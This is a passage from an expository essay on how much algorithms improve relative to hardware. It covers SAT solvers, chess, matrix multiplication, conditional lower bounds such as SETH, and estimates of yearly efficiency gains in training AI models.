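Memory use has improved even less often. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that nearly 80% of 118 families still needed as much working memory, asymptotically, as their first algorithm. That may be partly because first algorithms leave less room to reduce memory use than running time. A program has to spend at least one step on every number it stores, so memory use can't grow faster than running time, and it often grows more slowly.

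### Progress in whole fields

Grace instead looked at how well programs performed over the years, whatever the reason. She covered six areas, including machine learning. Her findings for the other five are below, with chess and Go listed separately.

| Area | Rate of progress | Part due to software |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers, 2007–2011 | 12–29% less time per year | Nearly all |
| Chess | 50 Elo points per year | About half |
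| Go | One handicap stone per year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits per year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
| Mixed-integer programming | Speed doubled each year | All |

Elo points measure playing strength. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against them. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so a player who needs one fewer stone each year is improving steadily.

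Grace concluded that software gains, measured in doublings, had been 50–100% as large as hardware gains. This means that while hardware became 1,000 times faster, software became about 30 to 1,000 times faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes this literature similarly: algorithmic gains were often equivalent to doubling computing power every one to two years, though some fields stagnated.

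The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that, for chess and Go, Grace estimated how much a doubling of hardware adds to a program's rating and credited software with the rest of the improvement. Any error in the hardware estimate therefore changes the software estimate by the same amount. The rate for mixed-integer programming relies on Bixby's multiplied speedups, which are probably too high. Grace's summary gives 5–15% a year for SAT solvers, which is less than most of the rates in her tables. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50–100% estimate "with low confidence".

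In most of these areas, progress looked fairly smooth over periods of a few years, but there were exceptions. In one annual Go contest, the handicap at which programs could beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, and in another three-year stretch it didn't fall at all. In chess, nearly all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came in one jump in 2008, when a new version of the program Rybka took the lead. One rating list switched to faster computers at about the same time, which by itself raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But two other lists also recorded a jump without changing their hardware, so at least part of it came from Rybka.

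### How much computing power explains

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute much more of the improvement to hardware. They plotted performance in five areas against the computing power that programs used, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, and fitted a straight line.

| Area | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
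|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 0.3–0.36 °F less error | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

The results for protein folding and oil are weak. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 publications on protein folding but found usable data on computing power for only five systems. For oil, they planned to use four companies but kept only BP. They also removed the long-term trend from BP's success rate before analyzing it, because the easy oil had already been found.

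A larger problem is that the percentage "explained" by computing power shows only how closely performance follows it, and software was improving over the same years. If hardware and software each added exactly 20 Elo points to chess programs every year, while computing power grew at a constant rate, the points on the graph would form a perfect line. Computing power would then explain 100% of the variation, even though software had contributed half the progress.

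Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that the share for computing power implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also argue that the link is causal, because people in these fields run experiments showing that more computing power improves results. Those experiments are good evidence that hardware matters, but they don't show that it accounts for 88% of progress in chess.

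Tests that keep the chess program the same are a better guide. In the 1970s, looking one move further ahead took about six times the speed and gained a program about 200 Elo points. That equals about 260 points for a tenfold increase in speed, in line with the 242 above. But the benefit shrank as programs got stronger. Grace's collected estimates for programs of the 2000s range from zero to 60 points per doubling of speed, or at most 200 for a tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues also cite a test which suggests that software contributed much more than 12%. According to the test, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 100 MHz computer from 1994 would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer that checked 200 million positions a second, to beat him in 1997. Grace's estimate of roughly half is therefore more believable for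 chess.

### Sudden steps and smooth curves

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent steps, while Grace found mostly smooth progress. Both can be right because they measured different things. Sherry and Thompson tracked asymptotic cost. For a single, precisely defined problem at a fixed size, that cost stays the same until somebody finds a better method, so it can only fall in steps. It doesn't reflect better code or smaller constants, which tend to come gradually.

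A field's overall performance is an average over many problem instances, which may improve at different times. Suppose a test set has ten instances that each take 100 seconds. Each year, a new method makes one of them 100 times faster and doesn't change the other nine.

| Year | Instances improved | Geometric mean (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 63 | 901 |
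| 5 | 5 | 10 | 505 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.6 | 109 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The geometric mean falls by 37% every year, so its graph on a logarithmic scale is a straight line, even though every gain behind it was a sudden factor of 100. A company that needs only one of the instances gets no benefit for years and then all of it at once. A company that has to solve all ten, one after another, sees little change until the end, because the instances that are still slow take up most of the time. Its total time falls elevenfold in the tenth year alone.

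Records of real SAT instances look much like this. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected the best solving times for several instances, and Grace reproduces them. Five of the instances are shown below, labelled A to E, with times in seconds.

| Instance | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| B | 1,805 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| C | over 3,000 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
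| D | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | 2.9 |
| E | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

Solving instance B became about 16,000 times faster between 1994 and 1996. It isn't clear which computers were used, but no hardware improved that much in those two years. The likely cause is clause learning, which the Grasp solver of 1996 used. Instance D wasn't solved until 2001, and instance E remained unsolved.

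The SAT competitions that Grace analysed show the same spread on a smaller scale. On instances that appeared in two consecutive contests, two years apart, the best time fell by 35% on average. The reductions were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%, and a few instances took longer than before.

Many small changes to one program also produce a smooth curve. For example, twenty changes that each cut the running time by 10% make a program about eight times faster. A single eightfold speedup is a different kind of progress, but over the same period it would give the same yearly average.

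An average across many problem instances hides sudden gains on individual instances only when those gains come at different times. If one change helps most instances at once, the average jumps too, as it did in 1998 when CPLEX's developers added their backlog of ideas and the solver became more than ten times faster. A smooth record shows that no such change happened during the period, but it doesn't show that such a change was impossible.

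A huge efficiency gain can also look like ordinary progress if one measures only the results. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, if weather forecasting took 1,000 times less computation and forecasters used the whole saving for more detailed calculations, the error in a three-day forecast would fall by about one degree Fahrenheit.

### Which programs get measured

Published examples of progress tend to be the fast-improving ones, because people write about those. Marques-Silva chose his instances to show how much SAT solvers had improved. On instance B in the table, solvers became 180,000 times faster in seven years, or between five and six times faster each year. In the competitions of 2007 to 2011, they became only about 1.2 times faster each year on practical and handmade instances. Selection probably explains a good part of this gap, but not all of it, because clause learning arrived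 in the earlier period.

Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective collections, and problems singled out early more than those chosen after they had improved. She thinks many of her own estimates are optimistic. Her estimate for physics simulation is a clear example, because her main source was the same funding request that contained the multigrid table. The request also quotes a claim that, between 1970 and 1995, computers became a thousand times faster while algorithms made simulations of a simple model of magnetism ten million times faster, a gain that few other fields are likely to have matched.

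Sherry and Thompson's sample is fairer but still has some of this bias. Textbook authors like problems with clever solutions, because these teach students something, and tend to leave out problems for which nobody has beaten brute force. The maximum-subarray problem is in the survey for much the same reason that Bentley wrote about it. The true share of problems whose algorithms have barely improved may therefore well be higher than half.

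Developers also improve what they measure. A contest that ranks solvers by speed will produce faster solvers, but most software has no such contest. In 1995, Niklaus Wirth, designer of the programming language Pascal, complained that software was getting slower more rapidly than hardware was getting faster, which is now known as Wirth's law. If a new computer does ten times as many steps per second but the new version of a program needs twenty times as many, the user waits twice as long.

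Wirth's law is a complaint rather than a measured trend. None of the surveys above tests it, because none covers office programs, websites or other everyday software. The matrix multiplication timings show how much speed inefficient code can lose, but every version ran on the same modern machine, so they can't show whether typical software has become more wasteful over time.

Grace points out that developers want software to be general, usable and easy to maintain as well as fast, and that they sometimes give up speed for these other qualities. As computers get faster, developers can give up more speed before users complain. So SPECInt scores may overstate how much faster computing became for ordinary users, and some everyday programs could become many times faster without any new algorithm, if someone thought rewriting them was worth the labour.

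## Conditions that make a large gain possible

Nearly half of the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey have barely improved, so it would help to know what sets the others apart. The cases so far suggest six conditions that make a large gain more likely:

1. The best known method takes far more steps than any proven minimum.
2. People need to solve problems large enough for slower growth to outweigh constant factors.
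3. Real instances have structure that a program can exploit.
4. The task tolerates some error.
5. Hardware and data make the new method usable.
6. Few people have worked on the problem, or the baseline is weak.

### Room below the current method

In 1947, solving Poisson's equation by elimination on an n × n × n grid took about n⁷ operations, but the proven minimum was n³, so there was room for a large gain. Sorting a list by comparing its items leaves almost no such room, as a short proof shows.

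A comparison sort orders a list using only checks of which of two items should come first. Each check has two outcomes, so k checks can produce at most 2ᵏ different series of outcomes. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. If two of these orders produced the same outcomes, the program would rearrange both in the same way and get at least one wrong. So 2ᵏ must be at least n!, which means k must be at least log₂(n!).

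Three items have six possible orders, and two comparisons have only four outcomes, so sorting three items takes at least three comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, the minimum is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, never needs more than 18.95 million, so no comparison sort can improve on its worst case by as much as 3%.

A lower bound applies only to methods that satisfy its assumptions. To sort a million people by age, a program can count how many people have each age and then write out the list in order, without comparing any two people. This method, counting sort, takes about 4n steps by Sherry and Thompson's count, or about four million here. They treat sorting with and without comparisons as separate algorithm families because textbooks cover the two separately.

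Proofs that cover every possible method are much harder. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) describes them as far beyond current techniques for general models of computation. Computer scientists therefore often settle for a conditional lower bound, a proof that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another, which experts think has none.

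The best-known example is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The edit distance from "kitten" to "sitting" is three. The standard method fills in a table with one cell for each pair of positions in the two texts, so two texts of n letters need about n² cells, or a trillion cells for texts of a million letters. Despite decades of attempts, the best exact method known by 2015 was faster than n² by a factor of only about log² n, according to *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends* (2015).

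Backurs and Indyk (2014), in *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time*, linked this problem to SAT. One splits a formula's N variables into two halves, each with 2^(N/2) combinations of values, and lists the clauses that each combination doesn't satisfy. The formula can be made true if a combination from the first half and one from the second have no unsatisfied clause in common. Finding such a pair is called the orthogonal vectors problem. Backurs and Indyk encoded the two sets of lists as two long texts whose edit distance shows whether such a pair exists.

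Each text has roughly 2^(N/2) letters, so the n² method takes about 2ᴺ steps, no better than trying every combination. A method that took n^1.9 steps would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps. That would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), the conjecture that no fixed saving of this kind works for clauses of every length.

*Quadratic Conditional Lower Bounds for String Problems and Dynamic Time Warping* (2015) judged SETH "unlikely to fail", given the lack of progress over decades. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced SAT algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, accept the refutation and give the new running time as 2 to the power of O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. They also point out that a weaker 1990 conjecture survives and supports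 many of the same lower bounds with slightly smaller exponents.

The new algorithms don't make edit distance faster to compute. Backurs and Indyk showed that fast edit distance would give fast SAT, but the reverse doesn't follow. The algorithms remove one reason to think that fast edit distance is impossible, but another remains, because a much faster edit-distance program would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem faster than anyone knows how to. Still, the episode shows that a conditional lower bound rests mostly on past failures to find faster algorithms, which are much weaker evidence than the proof for sorting.

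### Problems large enough to benefit

The same month, Alman and Vassilevska Williams broke another supposed limit, this one on the 3SUM problem, which is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long conjectured that this takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. The new method takes n^1.9992, which is only about 1% fewer steps for a list of a million numbers, even if the constant factors are equal.

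The new SAT algorithms are even further from practical use. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof without assessing whether it is correct. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every combination only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too long for anyone to ever write down.

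People often search large collections for the item most similar to a given one. Sherry and Thompson calculate that, ignoring constants, better algorithms improved this search by a factor of 15 for 100 items and about four million for 100 million items.

Matrix multiplication is the clearest case of theory advancing while practice hardly changed. Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

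- P₁ = a(f − h)
- P₂ = (a + b)h
- P₃ = (c + d)e
- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
- P₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The top row of the product is P₅ + P₄ − P₂ + P₆ and P₁ + P₂. The bottom row is P₃ + P₄ and P₅ + P₁ − P₃ − P₇. In P₁ + P₂, for example, the ah terms cancel, leaving af + bh.

This takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile if the letters are single numbers. But they can also be large blocks of a matrix, and adding two blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. The program can use the same method to multiply the blocks, so doubling a matrix's width multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight. The total work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81.

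Using Strassen's method down to blocks of eight by eight would cut the operations for the 4,096-wide matrices in the Python experiment from 137 billion to 54 billion, a factor of 2.5. The actual speedup would be smaller, because the extra additions use each number only once and leave the arithmetic units idle. Most software still uses the standard method.

Mathematicians have since lowered the exponent, written ω, much further. The table follows the histories in Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026). The last column is calculated from the exponents, on the unrealistic assumption that every method has the same constant factor.

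| Year | Method | Exponent | Gain over n³ at n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen's seven products | 2.81 | 5 |
| 1987 | Strassen's laser method | 2.479 | 76 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.376 | 180 |
| 2025 | Refined laser method | 2.371339 | 187 |
| August 2026 | The same, optimised by computer | 2.371177 | 187 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's method using polynomials | 2.25 | 512 |

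The newest methods have constant factors too large for practical use because a lower exponent requires a recipe for a larger block. Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications. Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs, reduced this to 48 for complex numbers. Used repeatedly, that recipe gives an exponent of 2.79. To reach 2.25, a four-by-four recipe could use no more than 22 multiplications. Recipes that get close to 2.25 work only on enormous blocks, and a matrix smaller than one block gains nothing from them. Pass, who constructed an explicit algorithm for the new exponent, calls it "galactic" because of its huge constants.

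The exponent of 2.25 itself looks secure. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) gives another version of the proof, in addition to Pass's, and shows that the proof's present ingredients can't produce a lower exponent. In November, OpenAI made the stronger claim that no exact method can get below 2.25. This would be a surprise, because mathematicians have often conjectured an exponent of 2, the minimum needed to write down the answer (Alman and Li, 2026).

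As of early December, independent experts had not confirmed OpenAI's lower bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. A computer-checked version covers only part of the result. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims to have proved that the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's bound, so at least one of the two claims is wrong.

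### Structure and tolerance for error

Most coefficients in real linear programs are zero, and solvers gained a lot by exploiting this. Logical formulas can also have useful structure. Dias and Lima give the example of a formula whose 100 variables split into two groups of 50, with no clause linking the groups. A program can count the valid combinations in each group separately and multiply the two counts, so it checks 2 × 2⁵⁰ combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰, a reduction by a factor of more than 500 trillion.

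Formulas with a few links between groups still allow part of this saving. But in a random formula with several clauses per variable, many clauses link the groups no matter how the variables are divided, so the problem can't be split without a lot of computation. A solver can therefore be excellent on chip designs and poor on random formulas of the same size.

If a task allows some error, a program can sometimes avoid a barrier that applies to exact methods. OpenAI claimed in October 2026 that it could estimate edit distance to within any chosen percentage in nearly linear time. *Edit Distance Approximation* (2026) explains that for years before this, methods substantially faster than n² could only guarantee an answer within about three times the true distance. OpenAI's method requires every edit to count equally, so it doesn't help users who want to weight some edits more heavily.

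Accepting a small chance of a wrong answer can be as useful as accepting a slightly inaccurate one. To check whether an n-by-n matrix C is the product of A and B, a program can choose a random column r of zeros and ones, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r. Each of these three products takes about n² multiplications. The test detects a wrong C at least half the time, so 20 tests, each with a new random column, would miss a wrong answer less than once in a million. For 4,096-wide matrices, 20 tests take about two billion operations, compared with 137 billion for multiplying A and B again.

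Chen (2026) argues in *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* that checking a matrix product with certainty has the same exponent as computing it. Generative AI developed the core of the proof, which Chen is still inviting others to verify.

Other tasks don't allow this shortcut. An engineer who uses a SAT solver to prove that a chip has no fault can't accept a combination that satisfies only 99.9% of the clauses, because the fault may be in the remaining 0.1%.

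### Usable hardware and neglected problems

The gain from a new algorithm can depend heavily on hardware. First-order methods for linear programming caught up with a leading commercial solver only when they ran on GPUs. The FFT became widely useful only when there were both computers to run it and enough data to analyze, since few people needed the Fourier transform of thousands of readings until electronic instruments could record them.

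Problems that few people have worked on also tend to offer larger gains. Kadane found the best method for the maximum-subarray problem within a minute of hearing about it. Sherry and Thompson describe a similar case, the problem of arranging a search tree so that the items looked up most often are the quickest to reach. The obvious method takes exponential time, but in 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³, and Hu and Tucker reduced it to n log n.

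CPLEX could become ten times faster in one release because commercial solvers for mixed-integer programs had not yet implemented many published ideas. A weak baseline can also make a large gain possible, even when researchers haven't neglected anything. The 54,000-fold gain from plain Python to tuned C was available only to someone who wasn't already using a ready-made library.

Between 1990 and August 2026, many researchers worked on matrix multiplication but lowered its exponent by only about 0.005. François Le Gall, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, described the gains since 1987 as "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" in Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). OpenAI then lowered the exponent by 0.12 in one month. Heavy earlier effort therefore makes a large gain less likely but doesn't rule one out, at least in theory.

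### Where improvements come from

Progress in algorithms has three common explanations. One is that somebody has a good idea, which could have come at almost any time. Another is that an idea becomes useful only once machines and problems are large enough. The third is that people find improvements by running many experiments, which takes computing power. After hardware stops improving, progress could continue at the same rate if good ideas alone drive it, but it should slow down if experiments drive it.

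Kadane's and Strassen's methods are the best examples of gains that came from insight alone, since finding them took no computing power. Clause learning is also a fairly good example. Grasp, an early solver that used it, solved almost as many instances on a computer from 1999 as on one from 2019, so the method didn't need later hardware to work.

The FFT fits the second explanation best. If the idea alone had been enough, it would have spread soon after Gauss had it, around 1805. The fast multipole method is a weaker example, since interest in it revived as problems grew large enough to justify its constant factor. For cutting planes, however, neglect explains at least part of the 44-year delay between their first use and the CPLEX release of 1998. The developers added many old ideas at once in that release, and hardware didn't suddenly improve that year.

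Solver development relies heavily on experiments, because no formula predicts which rule will work best on real models. Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 models, which would have taken more than 21 years of processor time if every run had reached the 30,000-second limit.

In matrix multiplication, a new idea brought a much larger gain than refining existing methods. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to optimise the existing approach and lowered the exponent by 0.00016. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered it by another 0.00002. OpenAI's new mathematical approach lowered it hundreds of times further than those two steps combined. However, OpenAI credits its papers to an unnamed AI model, so finding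 the idea may have taken a lot of computing power.

No single explanation covers all these cases. Larger machines and problems best explain when people adopted the FFT and similar methods, while experiments matter most for solvers. Grace found that software and hardware gains were often of similar size, as one would expect if computing power drives much of the progress in algorithms, but her data are too uneven for this to be strong evidence.

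### Scoring six problems

The table below scores six problems on the conditions, the first four as they stood just before their large gains and the last two as they stand now. "Not needed" means the main gain didn't depend on that condition.

All four successes involved large problem sizes, suitable hardware and a wide gap between the standard method and any known minimum. The FFT needed neither special structure nor tolerance for error, so those two conditions can help but aren't essential. Matrix multiplication also has a wide gap, but its users' matrices are far too small for the newest methods.

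The scores are judgements made by someone who already knows how each case turned out. The list comes from past successes, and nobody has tested whether it predicts future ones. A fair test would score a broad sample of problems as they stood in, say, 1970, without looking at later results, and then check which ones improved.

| Problem | Wide gap | Large problems | Useful structure | Tolerates error | Hardware and data | Neglect or weak baseline |
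|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Poisson's equation (multigrid) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Linear programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| SAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Comparison sorting | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

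## How fast AI has become cheaper to train and run

Sorting a list has one correct result, but translating a text or answering questions well does not, so researchers judge AI models by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Scores on different benchmarks can't be converted into one another. Even on the same benchmark, some five-point gains can be harder to achieve than others. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% removes nearly all the remaining errors, while going from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half.

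A benchmark also can't measure further progress once the best models score close to 100%, and older models often score close to zero on its harder replacement. Few benchmarks therefore cover a long period. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, programs took 15 years to match people at reading handwritten digits (MNIST), seven years at classifying photographs (ImageNet), and nine months on a language test (GLUE). Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

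### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

One way around these problems is to pick a score and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet named the right object 79.1% of the time when allowed five guesses per photograph. They then trained newer models, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched that score.

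By 2019, the best model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and did half as many operations in each pass. The required compute fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The figure depends on some arbitrary choices, such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The gain also depends on the task. In translation, a transformer matched a 2014 model three years later with 61 times less compute, which is about a fourfold reduction each year.

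The choice of score matters even more. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that it can change the estimated rate by around a factor of ten. An old method can reach a low target score with a little more compute, so better software seems to contribute little. But the old method might need an impossible amount to reach a high score, so software seems to account for nearly all the progress. This way of measuring progress also can't measure anything until somebody has reached the target, so Hernandez and Brown left out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier programs.

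### Fitting a formula to many models

The other main method uses many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula for how badly each one predicts the next word of a text:

error = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. To include software progress, the formula multiplies N and D by factors that each grow at a steady yearly rate, as if a newer model had more parameters and more text than it really has. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of software progress.

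*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of nearly threefold each year. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold, while the compute developers used grew about a millionfold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and none of the models showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, partly because hardly anyone had trained the early designs with large amounts of compute. The paper's published version widened the interval for the halving time to between 2 and 22 months, equivalent to a yearly gain of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold.

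The formula assumes that every developer has equally good software in any given year, which is clearly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best software also train on the most text, their models are better for both reasons, but the formula attributes the whole difference to the text and underestimates software progress. If developers with worse software make up for it with more text, the formula makes text look less useful than it is and overestimates software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year came out as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

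Some evidence suggests that the error is an overestimate. In experiments that hold the software constant, the exponent b on training text is about 0.37, but the fit gave about 0.04. The growth rate for text is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so it could be nine times too high. Because this rate is logarithmic, if developers seemed to need 2.5 times less text each year, the corrected figure would be about 1.1 times less. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

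*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem, as well as the problem of benchmarks becoming too easy to tell newer models apart. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both tests. On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) gets 1.60 and GPT-5 (2025) gets 2.65.

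They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they used three families of Llama models from Meta. The four models in each family differ in size but share the same software and data, so differences between developers can't distort k. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

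Small errors in k have a large effect on the estimated gain because k is in the exponent. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the yearly gain is 4.5 times with a k of 0.20 and 12 times with a k of 0.12. The values of k estimated from the three Llama families fall in this range, and the resulting estimates of the yearly gain run from 1 to 50 times. Estimating k from all the models instead of the Llama families lowers the central estimate to 2.7 times, and using an ordinary regression raises it to 20 times.

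### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), which applies the fixed-score method to models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For each of a dozen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median gain was 16 times a year, and the weighted average was 57.

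The estimates for individual levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 times a year, which shows how little data each line is based on. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the highest figure. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week later, with similar capability and far less estimated compute, but software could hardly have improved that much in a week. Removing Grok 3 and another model that critics suspected of being wasteful lowers the average from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

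A comparison between two Alibaba models gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

Scher's figures are for matching an existing capability. That may be easier than reaching a new one with less compute, because developers can copy methods and train on the output of earlier models, whose training compute doesn't count towards the total. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises a related problem. The compute-equivalent gain is the extra compute that 2020 software would need to match a 2024 model. This may differ from the compute that 2024 software saves in matching a 2020 model, which is closer to what Scher measured.

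Anson Ho, lead author of both language-model studies, reviewed these and other estimates in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research institute. His list includes a later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold a year, which is no lower than the one Whitfill had criticised. Ho's own best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training.

| Source | Period or date | Method | Gain per year | Range |
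|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 (images) | Fixed score | 1.7 | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Fitted formula | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Published 2025 | Fitted formula | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | Published 2025 | Fitted formula | 6 | 1–50 (three model families) |
| Ho and colleagues, check | Published 2025 | Fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 (all levels) |
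| Scher | 2023–2025 | Fixed score | 16 or 57 | 2–200 (80%, around a personal guess of 20) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | 2026 | Judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

Several of the estimates use the same collection of compute figures and overlapping sets of models, so they are not independent. They may also be too high if developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally better at other work. But comparing two models directly avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, and does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from this that efficiency rose by a factor of two to five each year. Efficiency has therefore probably risen several-fold a year, and is unlikely to have risen as slowly as Moore's law, which is about 1.4 times a year.

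The data don't support a more exact figure, and small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones. Over five years, gains of twofold a year multiply to 32, tenfold to 100,000, and fiftyfold to more than 300 million.

### Gains after the main training run

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, and this stage has usually taken most of the compute. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools. They rarely publish how much compute post-training takes, so most of the estimates above measure pre-training compute well but post-training compute poorly. If a model owes much of its score to uncounted post-training compute, its software looks more efficient than it is.

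According to Epoch AI's summary, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated that most individual post-training methods improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would. The most important recent method produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models did as well as ordinary models with roughly ten times the training compute on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of mathematics problems. That equals about one year of progress at Ho's best guess of the annual rate, or two years if efficiency triples each year. Both benchmarks reward careful reasoning, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

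Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. But this acceleration began several months before the first reasoning models came out, and the method used to find it also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Reasoning models also cost more to use, because they generate many more tokens per answer. A developer pays for training once but pays to run the model for every answer, so the cheaper kind depends on how many answers people want. Suppose an ordinary model costs $100 million to train and one cent per answer, while an equally good reasoning model costs $10 million to train and ten cents per answer. The reasoning model saves $90 million in training but costs nine cents more per answer, so it is cheaper overall for fewer than a billion answers. Its compute-equivalent gain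 of ten reflects only the saving in training.

### What it costs to run a model

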